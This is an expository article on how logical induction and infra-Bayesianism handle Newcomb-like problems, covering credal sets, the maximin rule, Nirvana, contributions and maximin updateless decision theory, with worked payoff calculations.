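# Infra-Bayesian agents and logical inductors in Newcomb-like problems

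## Newcomb-like problems, logical induction and infra-Bayesian beliefs

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision in which something has predicted the agent, so the agent's situation depends on its policy as well as its actions. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history of observations. Textbook decision models can't represent this dependence because their environments respond only to the agent's actions. Two mathematical theories of uncertain reasoning handle such problems better. Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016), gives an agent probabilities for logical sentences, including sentences about its own future choices. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed since 2020, gives a learning agent sets of possible environments instead of a single probability distribution,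 and has it maximise its worst-case value. Infra-Bayesianism grew out of logical induction but abandoned much of it.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The agent can take either the first of two boxes or both. The second box holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor traditionally called Omega predicts the choice. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the first box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy points out that this requires nothing supernatural, because brains obey the laws of physics and a big enough computer could in principle simulate a person and read off the choice.

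| | Omega predicted the first box only | Omega predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the first box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory rates an action by its effects. The choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so the probability q that the first box is full is the same for either choice. Taking only the first box is worth 1,000,000q dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every q, so the causal agent takes both. If Omega predicts this correctly, the agent gets $1,000.

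Evidential decision theory rates an action by expected utility conditional on taking it, so the agent's choice counts as evidence about the prediction. Suppose Omega is right with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of $1,000,000r, and taking both has an expected payoff of $1,000,000(1 − r) + $1,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box if r exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. If Omega is always right, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

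An agent using updateless decision theory ranks whole policies by expected utility under its prior beliefs, before it has observed anything, and then follows the best policy whatever it observes. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing before it acts, so the updateless agent takes one box, as the evidential agent does. The two can choose differently when the agent receives information before acting. Kosoy's example is counterfactual mugging, where the policy with the higher expected profit requires the agent to pay after a coin has landed the wrong way. Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, though both would have committed to paying beforehand if given the means. In another problem, XOR blackmail, the evidential agent does badly and the causal agent does well. An updateless agent should succeed in all of these problems. According to Kosoy, nobody had given updateless decision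 theory a complete mathematical form, and Kosoy claims that infra-Bayesianism supplies one for a very large class of such problems.

### Why the world is missing from the agent's hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, weights them by prior probability, and updates the weights as it makes observations. Most theorems that support this procedure assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions converge to the true ones, a result called "merging of opinions". Without realizability, convergence is not guaranteed in general. Some results still hold for ergodic environments, roughly those that settle into a stationary pattern, but Kosoy regards ergodicity as too strong an assumption for realistic cases, because a world in thermodynamic equilibrium is stationary but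 nothing interesting happens there.

On AXRP, Kosoy gives two reasons why realizability fails for an agent that is part of its world. The first is a paradox of self-reference. An exact model of the world would contain an exact model of the agent and so predict its next act, but the agent could consult the prediction and do the opposite. The second is that the agent has to do computations with every hypothesis it considers, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent does. A world that contains the agent takes at least as much computation as the agent, so it cannot be one of these hypotheses. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls an environment non-realizable when the agent does not or cannot consider the truth possible at the outset.

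In Newcomb-like problems, too, the agent cannot fully describe its environment. If Omega can predict the agent, the agent cannot in general predict Omega, or the same loop would return. Kosoy attributes whatever infra-Bayesian agents achieve on Newcomb's problem to their ability to act well in such environments.

This argument covers only agents that are ordinary computer programs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) works with a predictor that does belong to its own hypothesis class. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some program, itself equipped with the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above a threshold p. When the probability equals p exactly, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program might ask whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the chance were above one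 half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would never print 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always print 1. The only consistent value is one half, with the oracle answering by a fair coin flip, which resolves the paradox. However, a program can at best approximate a reflective oracle in the limit, with no computable rate of convergence, so Kosoy's two reasons still apply to agents that must run on actual machines.

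### Logical induction

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, so the laws of probability require φ to be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian is therefore certain of every truth of arithmetic from the start. Real reasoners lack this certainty. For example, an agent that faces a copy of its own program knows which computation the copy runs, but is uncertain about the output because it has not yet finished that computation itself.

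Garrabrant and colleagues handle such uncertainty with an imaginary stock market. Each logical sentence has a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, and this price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. A price of 50 cents means that the reasoner gives the sentence an even chance and will buy or sell at that price. A deductive process, something like a community of mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database, publishes a growing finite list of theorems. The reasoner should price a sentence high before the process proves it, and low before the process refutes it.

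Traders enforce this. A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one per day, each of which turns the price history into an order to buy some sentences and sell others. Only traders whose strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n are considered. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof enters the database after the tenth purchase. Until then the shares might be worthless as far as the database can establish, so the worst-case net value of the trader's holdings falls to −$5. After the proof, the ten shares are worth $10 against a cost of $5, and each further day adds 50 cents of profit. The trader can therefore never lose more than $5, but its profit grows without limit.

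In general, a trader's holdings are valued each day under every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects the propositional connectives ("and", "or", "not") and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means the trader makes unbounded profit with bounded risk. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A logical inductor is a computable process that prices logical sentences and satisfies this criterion.

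Such processes exist for every deductive process, and the proof is constructive. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues list all the traders, merge them into a single "supertrader" that takes more of them into account each day, and post prices that leave it nothing to gain. This works only if a trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, because of sentences such as "my price in this market is below 50 cents". That sentence is true and worth buying when its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling short otherwise. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market would not clear at any price. If its order instead shrinks smoothly to zero and then reverses, there is a price in between at which it makes no trade. Self-referential sentences are therefore harmless here, although they rule out the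 exact self-model of the previous section. This matters for decisions because an agent needs to price sentences about an agent that reads those same prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from the logical induction criterion alone. If an efficient program can write down a pattern in provable sentences, prices come to reflect that pattern long before the individual sentences are proved. If no program with the inductor's running time can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Prices become logically consistent in the limit, and the inductor develops accurate beliefs about its own current prices.

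All of these hold asymptotically or in the limit, because the criterion counts a trader as exploiting the market only if its profit is unbounded. If a market sold "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents on a million days and then corrected itself, a trader could make $500,000, but this profit is finite and so does not violate the criterion. One can even replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite set of days with arbitrary ones and still have a logical inductor. The criterion therefore implies nothing about the price of a given sentence on a given day, and the known convergence bounds for the explicit construction are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting and ultimately impractical, and note that it does not make decisions.

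### Choosing with a logical inductor

Logical induction has no choice rule, and logical-inductor decision theory (LIDT) adds a simple one. In the formulation of Abram Demski, who has written on both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, the agent takes some bounded quantity U as its utility and decides by comparing the conditional expectation of U given each action.

The quantity U is a "logically uncertain variable", a formula that defines a single number the reasoner may not yet have computed. An example is the payoff of a program that plays Newcomb's problem against a simulation of itself. A logical inductor's prices give an expectation for U, much as probabilities give an expectation for a random variable. On day n, the LIDT agent uses that day's prices to compute E(U | A = a) for each action a, where A is the output of its own program on that day, and outputs the action with the highest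 value.

Suppose the inductor prices the four combinations in Newcomb's problem at 45 cents for "takes one box, and the first box is full", 5 cents for "takes one box, and it is empty", 5 cents for "takes both, and it is full", and 45 cents for "takes both, and it is empty". The prices for each action add up to 50 cents. Conditional on taking one box, the first box is full with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, so the expected payoff is $900,000. Conditional on taking both, it is full with probability 0.1, and the expected payoff is 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000, so the agent takes one box.

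LIDT is thus evidential decision theory with logical sentences in place of ordinary events, and its choices depend on how the conditional prices are set. The logical induction criterion corrects prices by letting traders profit from errors in them. But a bet conditional on an action that the agent never takes is cancelled, so traders can't profit from an error in its price. This is why LIDT fails even in a choice between five dollars and ten.

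### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Infra-Bayesianism starts from a different complaint about Bayesian reasoning, which economists and statisticians knew about long before anyone connected it with predictors. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduces it through the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People typically pay the same for a bet on red as for a bet on black from either urn, but they pay less for bets on the second urn. No prior probability produces this pattern. If a Bayesian thinks red has probability z, a $100 bet on red is worth 100z dollars and a $100 bet on black is worth 100(1 − z) dollars, so the two add up to $100 for either urn.

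In a variant of the second urn, 30 balls are known to be red, 30 are known to be black, and each of the other 40 may be either. The probability of drawing red then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent has no grounds for weighting one value in that range above another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. A credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, represents it as a single imprecise belief. Here the set contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7. The lower expectation of a payoff is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. For the bet on red, this is 0.3 × $100 = $30, which occurs when only 30 balls are red. For the bet on black, it is also $30, which occurs when only 30 balls are black. The first urn's credal set contains the single value 0.5, so bets on it are worth $50, and Ellsberg's subjects were consistent in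 preferring them.

The maximin rule has the agent choose the action with the highest lower expectation. Given a credal set κ and a reward r(a, b) for action a in state b, the agent picks the a that maximises the minimum, over distributions ν in κ, of the expected value of r(a, b) when b follows ν. Requiring κ to be convex does not affect this choice, because expected reward is linear in the distribution, so adding mixtures of a set's members never lowers the minimum. Infra-Bayesians imagine an adversary, called Murphy, who picks the worst member of the set. This gives the problem the structure of a two-player zero-sum game, although Kosoy stresses that no real opponent need exist. Murphy only represents caution about the part of the uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify.

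Randomising can help against Murphy, which it never does for an ordinary Bayesian. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin to choose between betting on red and black. If the true chance of red is q, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 100q + 0.5 × 100(1 − q) = $50 for every q. The coin raises the guaranteed value from $30 to $50, but only because Murphy chooses the mixture knowing the agent's probabilities but not the result of the flip. If the worst case may depend on the flip itself, the guarantee falls back to $30. This difference matters when the environment contains predictors.

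The agent's caution can lead it to refuse good bets. If 70 of the balls are red, the agent who values the bet on red at $30 will decline to buy it for $40, although its true value is $70. In return, the policy earns on average at least its lower expectation, as long as the urn's composition lies within the credal set. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa likewise state the theory's guarantees as lower bounds on expected utility, which the agent will exceed in a friendlier world.

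The same device also addresses the problem of realizability. On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a world that consists of an endless sequence of bits, in which every second bit is zero and the rest may follow any rule or none. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that give zeros in those places with certainty. The set is convex, since a mixture of two such distributions also gives zeros there. Because the hypothesis constrains only those bits, it is exactly true even if the others are arbitrarily complex or uncomputable.

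A Bayesian cannot get the same effect by averaging over the set, because the average is again a single distribution. It makes definite predictions about the unconstrained bits, and it must be simple if the agent is to compute it. Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as dogmatic in this respect, because they assign probability one to the world being computationally simple. An infra-Bayesian agent instead has a prior over credal sets, each a partial description of the world, and takes the worst case within each set. If the true environment lies in one of the sets, the agent can learn to exploit the regularity that the set describes. In this sense infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, since the true environment must still satisfy one of the hypotheses, though it need not be one itself.

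### What regret measures

Floors are useful only if an agent can reach them without knowing in advance which hypothesis is right, and the usual measure of this is regret. A policy's regret on a hypothesis is the value of the best policy for that hypothesis minus the value of the agent's own policy under it. In the classical setting, for example, two slot machines might pay 0.7 and 0.5 on average. An agent that knew this would expect 70 from 100 plays. An agent that plays the worse machine 20 times while finding out expects 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.5 = 66, so its regret is 4. Good learning algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than the number of plays, so the average loss per play approaches zero.

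For credal sets, both terms of the subtraction are guaranteed values. Over 100 draws from the partly known urn (with Murphy free to change the mixture within the limits each time), the coin-flipping policy guarantees $5,000 and a policy of always betting on red guarantees $3,000, so the red bettor has a regret of $2,000. The regret is the same even if the urn happens to favour red and the bettor collects $7,000. Kosoy accepts that this is a weaker notion than the one used for adversarial problems, which compares the agent's result with that of the best fixed action against what the adversary actually did. Its advantage is that it requires much less of the environment. Kosoy's example is a city's traffic lights, where drivers' reactions to a new setting may be erratic and still fall within known limits.

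The logical induction criterion has no counterpart to regret. It limits what traders earn from the agent's prices, but those earnings can differ from what the agent loses by choosing badly. For example, when bets in LIDT are cancelled, the traders earn nothing from them, while the agent may lose a great deal.

### From markets to sets of environments

Despite this contrast, infra-Bayesianism can be traced back to logical induction. *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, January 2017) extended the market beyond logic. It replaced truth assignments to sentences with any compact space X of possible outcomes, such as infinite sequences of observations or sequences of real numbers. Each day's prices become a single probability measure on X, and the growing list of theorems becomes a shrinking sequence of closed subsets of X.

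Kosoy's version keeps the traders' budgets and still merges all traders into one firm whose orders the market price must neutralise. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a price exists. Each day's price is a full probability measure, so prices are coherent from the first day, whereas a logical inductor's prices are coherent only in the limit. Kosoy achieves this by ignoring all computational considerations. The traders need not be efficient, and no program need be able to find the prices, so the construction loses the original purpose of logical induction, which was to reason well before a computation has finished.

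The next step was *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017), posted that May, which introduced the convex sets. It considers a forecaster who sees a sequence of observations and suspects that the process behind them satisfies one or more incomplete models, which are convex sets of probability measures over whole sequences. One example is the set of measures under which every odd-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. In another, the observations 0, 1 and 2 each have probability at least 0.1 at every step. This model fits any process observed through a sensor that, with probability 0.3, gives a uniformly random reading.

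The forecast is again a market price, and each incomplete model supplies gamblers who bet on it. Suppose the repetition model is true and the forecast gives the next repetition a probability of only 0.6. A gambler can then buy a ticket that pays $1 on "repeats" for 60 cents and gain 40 cents without risk. If the forecast kept making such errors, the gambler's profit would grow without limit, and the market is constructed to prevent that. This leads to the main theorem, that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. The convergence is weaker than in the Bayesian theorem on merging of opinions, and it covers the future only up to a horizon fixed in advance.

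The theorem's assumptions about the environment matter more here than the kind of convergence it proves. Within the limits of the model, the true process may be adversarial and may even depend on the forecast. The forecaster can therefore handle an environment that reacts to its predictions, which is much of what is needed for Newcomb's problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, announced the paper in 2018. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, highlights the application to environments at least as complex as the agent.

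Later work has narrowed the claim that prediction of this kind needs sets as hypotheses. Kusum recalls a theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on Solomonoff induction, the standard idealised Bayesian predictor, which mixes all computable hypotheses and favours the simple ones. Its ordinary form can fail to learn even that every second bit repeats the one before it, but a normalised version learns all computable patterns of this type. Kusum's own result concerns the predictor with a reflective oracle. A partial model can be extended to a complete hypothesis by copying the predictor's own forecasts wherever the model makes no prediction. This hypothesis belongs to the predictor's own class because the predictor does. The predictor's total log-loss can therefore exceed the hypothesis's by at most a constant that grows with the length of the model's description. If that constant is 50 bits,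 the predictor can give a certain repetition a probability of 50 per cent or lower no more than 50 times. More generally, when a model sets computable upper and lower limits on the next bit's probability, the forecasts approach the permitted range. A single mixture can therefore learn partial regularities, given an oracle that no working agent has. But this result concerns forecasting, and an agent that must act also needs to know what to do about the part of the world that the model does not describe.

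In 2020, Kosoy and Appel extended incomplete models to agents that act. They replaced the sequence of observations with an environment that responds to what the agent does, so an incomplete model became a set of environments from which Murphy chooses. They write that they first planned to describe the existing ideas on incomplete models in one short post, but the mathematics did not work. The obstacle was updating. An agent with a credal set could choose a policy once and stick to it, but if it updated in the obvious way, by conditioning every distribution in the set on what it had seen, it might no longer want to follow that policy.

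Their example has a fair coin, which the agent sees before it says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails; when the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them. Saying "tails" on tails is plainly right, since it helps in one environment and does no harm in the other. What remains is the answer to heads, and the expected earnings before the flip are these:

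| Answer when the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

"Tails" is therefore better in advance. Suppose the coin then comes up heads, and the agent conditions both environments on this. Each gave heads a probability of one half, so neither is ruled out. Saying "heads" earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and saying "tails" earns the reverse. The worst case is 0 for both, so the agent is indifferent between a good policy and a bad one.

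The agent can fix this by keeping track of the branch that did not happen. Weighted by the one-half chance of tails, the tails branch contributes an expected value of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent attaches these amounts to the two environments and leaves the remaining probabilities at one half instead of scaling them back up to one, its comparison after the flip matches the table exactly, and it again prefers "tails". Each element of an infra-Bayesian belief is therefore a measure, which need not add up to one, together with a number for the value from branches that did not happen. This lets the agent update on what it sees and still act as its earlier self would have wished, which is the behaviour that defines updateless decision theory.

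With the move to acting agents, Diffractor and Vanessa also changed the basic object to a belief function, which maps each policy to the set of outcome measures Murphy may pick from. They did this because two different sets of environments may offer exactly the same prospects to every policy, in which case nothing the agent could do would tell them apart. Since Murphy chooses after the policy is given, a belief function can represent a predictor, provided the rewards are such that Murphy never gains from a false prediction.

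Imprecise probability predates infra-Bayesianism. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy lists the pair's contributions as a new mathematical language for imprecise probability, some work on the update rule, the link with reinforcement learning and its regret bounds, and the application to Newcomb-like problems. The notation has changed since 2020, and the pair now recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers instead of their own introduction.

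Like the logical inductor of 2016, the infra-Bayesian theory of 2020 aims to learn a regularity in a world too complex to model. It replaces the market of traders with a prior over sets. It has no prices on logical sentences, so an infra-Bayesian agent of this kind has no built-in beliefs about what its own source code will output.

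## Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor

An ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions, so no single environment can express that Omega has predicted the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel instead use a separate environment for each prediction Omega might have made, and Murphy chooses among them. Murphy knows the agent's policy when choosing, so the agent's situation can depend on its policy even though no individual environment does. Kosoy and Appel must then make Murphy choose the environment in which Omega's prediction is true.

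### One environment for each prediction

The construction starts from a policy-dependent environment, a function that maps the agent's policy, the history so far and the latest action to a probability distribution over the next observation. Fixing the policy input gives an ordinary environment, which depends only on the history and the action. Doing this for every policy gives one environment for each prediction Omega could make. The fixed policy is the environment's hard-coded policy, which may differ from the policy the agent actually follows.

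In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing before it acts, so it has only two deterministic policies, and the construction gives two environments, one for each policy. In one, Omega has predicted that the agent will take only the first box, so that box is full. In the other, Omega has predicted that the agent will take both boxes, so the first box is empty.

With only these two environments, Murphy would always choose the one with the empty box, where taking one box earns nothing and taking both earns $1,000. The agent would therefore take both boxes, as a causal agent would and for much the same reason, since the contents of the box do not depend on its choice.

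Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule. If the agent ever acts against the hard-coded policy, it goes to Nirvana, a fictitious observation that ends the history and counts as infinite reward. The payoffs are then as follows:

| | Omega predicted the first box only | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the first box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

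Murphy picks the worst outcome for the agent and so avoids Nirvana, which leaves only the correct prediction in each row. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

Kosoy points out on AXRP that nothing the agent observes could contradict the hypothesis that a false prediction leads to Nirvana (infinite reward), odd as that hypothesis may seem. Omega is never wrong, so the agent never sees what would follow a false prediction.

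The agent also does not pursue Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel require that, for every policy and every hypothesis, Murphy has at least one option with no chance of Nirvana, so the worst case is always finite. Deleting every option that involves Nirvana from the belief function would not change the value of any policy.

Kosoy and Appel proved that a belief function without Nirvana can also be converted back into a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana if the problem is pseudocausal, meaning that a false prediction always leaves some chance of reaching the situation that refutes it. Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal because the agent has to choose, and its choice immediately refutes a false prediction. If the boxes are transparent, a false prediction can prevent the agent from ever reaching the situation that would refute it, and the conversion can fail.

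### How good Nirvana has to be

A finite reward for Nirvana is enough in Newcomb's problem. If Nirvana is worth N dollars, taking one box guarantees the smaller of 1,000,000 and N, and taking both guarantees the smaller of 1,000 and N. The agent takes one box as long as N exceeds 1,000.

The size of the Nirvana reward, N, matters more when a false prediction might go unrefuted. Suppose ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1, and a true prediction gives the agent 0.5. A false prediction gives the agent N if it reaches the situation that refutes the prediction, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Murphy then compares 0.5 with pN. If N is 1, the best ordinary reward, Murphy will predict falsely whenever p is below 0.5. If N is infinite, any positive p deters Murphy from predicting falsely.

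Kosoy and Appel also considered a finite Nirvana that pays the maximum reward in every round after the contradiction. This has little effect when the contradiction is improbable, as in the example, or comes late. If each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, maximum rewards that start after 1,000 rounds are worth about 0.00004 of the same rewards starting now. Kosoy and Appel used infinite reward in 2020 because it covers more decision problems, although they considered the finite version more elegant and closer to learning theory.

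Infinite reward fails if the agent can randomise. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two choices contradicts each hard-coded policy half the time. Its expected reward is infinite in both environments, so it would rate the coin toss above either choice. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only deterministic policies. An agent can then randomise only through an action such as consulting a random number generator, which is part of the environment. They also consider this more realistic, because a real agent may have no source of randomness, or one that is biased or insecure.

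Infinite reward also interferes with updating. If a branch that did not happen led to Nirvana, the number used to track such branches would be infinite and would outweigh everything else. Kosoy and Appel therefore have to remove the affected measures before updating.

The device also relies on the agent assuming the worst case. An agent that assumed the best case would need the opposite convention, infinite punishment for contradicting the prediction, and would then also take one box. If a worst-case agent used infinite punishment, Murphy would always choose a false prediction, and every policy would look equally bad. Nirvana is therefore best understood as a way to exclude some of Murphy's options, not as a claim about what would happen if Omega made a mistake.

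### Contradictions as missing probability

Kosoy says on AXRP that Nirvana began as an ad hoc idea and that a better interpretation came later. A false prediction can lead to an empty set of probability distributions, which represents an impossible event, instead of to a state of infinite reward. The agent values a set by the minimum over its members. Adding members can only lower a minimum, so by convention the minimum over an empty set is infinite. The infinite reward then follows from treating false predictions as impossible. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, had thought the infinite reward was a bit of a hack and found this version more natural.

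The current version of the theory keeps impossibility but drops the infinity. It uses losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) instead of rewards, so Murphy now maximises loss. It replaces probability distributions with contributions. A contribution θ on a finite set X gives each outcome x a number θ(x) between 0 and 1, and these numbers sum to at most 1. If they sum to exactly 1, θ is an ordinary probability distribution. Any shortfall from 1 is the probability of a logical contradiction. The expected loss is the sum of θ(x)L(x) over all outcomes, where L(x) is the loss from x.

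Murphy chooses from a set of contributions that must be closed and convex. The set must also contain the zero contribution, which assigns 0 to every outcome, and if it contains a contribution, it must contain all smaller ones. These last two requirements do not affect any decision, because smaller contributions have smaller losses and Murphy maximizes loss, but they ensure that the set is never empty. An impossible event is now represented by the set containing only the zero contribution, which has an expected loss of 0.

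Missing mass therefore adds nothing to the expected loss, as if the agent had received the best finite reward with that probability. In the earlier example, a true prediction has a loss of 0.5, and a false one has a loss of 1 − p, because a share p of the mass is missing. Murphy again predicts falsely when p is below 0.5. A 1 per cent chance of contradiction lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.99, whereas a 1 per cent chance of an infinitely good Nirvana would have ruled out the false prediction. But all values stay between 0 and 1, and the agent can randomise without producing infinities.

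### The calculation

A Newcomb-like problem can be written as a decision process using contributions. The problem itself consists of a rule ν, which gives a distribution over the next observation for each policy and each sequence of observations so far, and a loss function for complete episodes. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected loss when Omega predicts it correctly.

The standard model for an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment is a partially observed decision process, or POMDP. The state changes at random in response to the agent's actions, and the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. In a supra-POMDP, each transition returns a set of contributions, and Murphy picks one of them. To turn a Newcomb-like problem into a supra-POMDP, one lets each state consist of a predicted policy and the observations made so far in the episode. The agent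 sees only the latest observation, so the prediction remains hidden. Murphy chooses the prediction at the start of the episode, and the transitions then follow three rules:

| Situation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The episode is not over, and the action agrees with the predicted policy | The prediction stays the same, and the next observation follows ν |
| The episode is not over, and the action contradicts the predicted policy | The transition returns only the zero contribution, and the process stops |
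| The episode is over | Murphy chooses a new prediction, and the next episode begins |

Each episode of Newcomb's problem contains one choice, after which the agent observes how much money it receives. Under ν, the agent gets $1,000,000 if Omega predicts one box and $1,000 if Omega predicts both. The loss is 0 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000. It doesn't have to be defined for $1,001,000, because the agent can never receive that amount in this model.

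Suppose the agent takes one box. If Murphy has predicted this, the agent receives $1,000,000 with certainty and the loss is 0. If Murphy has predicted both boxes, the result is the zero contribution, whose loss is also 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.

Now suppose the agent takes both boxes. If Murphy predicted this, the agent receives $1,000 and the loss is 1. If Murphy predicted one box, the result is the zero contribution, with a loss of 0. The worst-case loss is 1, so the agent prefers one box. Murphy cannot change this by mixing the two predictions, because the expected loss of a mixture lies between the losses of its parts.

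When the agent takes one box, Murphy is indifferent between the true and false predictions only because the scale gives $1,000,000 the same loss as a contradiction. If the scale instead ran from a loss of 0 for $1,001,000 to a loss of 1 for $0, the worst-case loss would be about 0.001 for taking one box and about 0.999 for taking both. Murphy would then strictly prefer the true prediction in either case.

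Under the resulting belief function, an agent that takes one box receives $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both receives $1,000. An ordinary environment in which taking one box causes the opaque box to be full and taking both causes it to be empty has the same belief function, so the agent cannot distinguish the two. Even a causal agent would take one box if it believed it was in the ordinary environment.

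A defender of taking both boxes could object that this begs the question, because the belief function leaves out the fact that the choice does not cause the box to be full. Kosoy responds on AXRP by asking what model an agent would arrive at if it played the game many times, whereas philosophers usually begin with a causal diagram of the problem. Such an agent would never see $1,001,000, so a model that omits this outcome would fit everything it observed. This shows that an agent can do well against Omega without representing causal structure, but it does not settle whether causal structure should matter to a rational agent.

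The calculation also holds when the agent plays repeatedly. Over ten episodes, a policy that takes both boxes three times has a worst-case average loss of 0.3. Murphy cannot raise this with a false prediction. If the agent contradicts a prediction in the fifth episode, the entire history becomes impossible, which cancels the losses of every episode, including the first four. If Nirvana gave the maximum reward only from the fifth episode onwards, the earlier losses would remain. An agent must therefore take one box in nearly every episode to have low regret on this hypothesis. The calculation does not show whether an agent can learn the hypothesis.

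### Updateless choice in general

In 2020, Kosoy and Appel proved that infra-Bayesian agents can reproduce updateless decision theory well beyond Newcomb's problem. Their theorem starts with a set S of policy-dependent environments. A belief function then maps each policy to the distributions over outcomes that the policy produces in the members of S when it is also the predicted policy. This construction doesn't need Nirvana because there are no false predictions to exclude.

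Kosoy and Appel then add mixtures, limits and measures that are never the worst case, and put all the values on a common scale, to meet their other conditions for a hypothesis. None of this changes how the policies rank. The theorem is that, for any utility function, the best policies under the finished belief function are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected utility over S.

If S contains a single environment, this is ordinary updateless decision theory. If S contains several, the agent applies the maximin rule to whole policies, which Kosoy and Appel call maximin updateless decision theory. The theorem also covers environments where the predictor makes mistakes or where there is no predictor.

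For example, suppose the agent knows only that Omega's accuracy r is between 0.5 and 0.6. In the worst case, taking one box is worth $500,000 (when r is 0.5) and taking both is worth $401,000 (when r is 0.6), so the maximin agent takes one box. An updateless agent certain that r is 0.5 would take both, since that is worth $501,000 rather than $500,000. If Omega is only guessing, the maximin agent gets $1,000 less than it would by taking both.

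The theorem describes how an agent should choose once it knows how its situation depends on its policy, but not how the agent can find this out, so the policy-dependent environments have to come from elsewhere. In Newcomb's problem, the description of Omega makes clear what depends on the agent's policy. The dependence is less clear when, for example, the other party is a program that resembles the agent but is not an exact copy.

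The theorem also does not make the hard-coded environments redundant. A belief function built this way may be acausal, meaning that a false prediction could prevent the agent from reaching the situation that would refute it. Ordinary environments with Nirvana may then be unable to reproduce the belief function. When they can, the extra structure is useful because a supra-POMDP is much more restricted than an arbitrary belief function, which improves the chance of finding a practical algorithm.

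### The continuity condition

The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the environment now. More precisely, for every tolerance ε there must be a time n such that any two policies that agree up to time n lead to probabilities of what happens now that differ by at most ε. The same n must work for every environment in S.

Some repeated versions of Newcomb's problem satisfy this condition. Suppose Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. If the agent changes its policy for round 1,000,000, this affects the boxes only from about round 999,900 onwards, so the condition holds. It also holds if Omega examines the agent's entire policy, as long as the distant parts have little influence. For example, each future round in which the agent would take both boxes could lower the chance of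 a full box now, by an amount that halves with every round of delay.

The condition rules out a version in which Omega fills the box only if the agent will take one box in every round forever. In that version, Omega would leave the box empty today if the agent took both boxes even once, however far in the future.

Kosoy and Appel need the condition to prove that a best policy exists, because without it there may be none. Suppose Omega pays the agent 1 − 1/n dollars today if it predicts that the agent will first take both boxes in round n, and pays nothing if it predicts that the agent will never do so. The agent can always get more by planning to wait one more round, but it gets nothing if it plans to wait forever.

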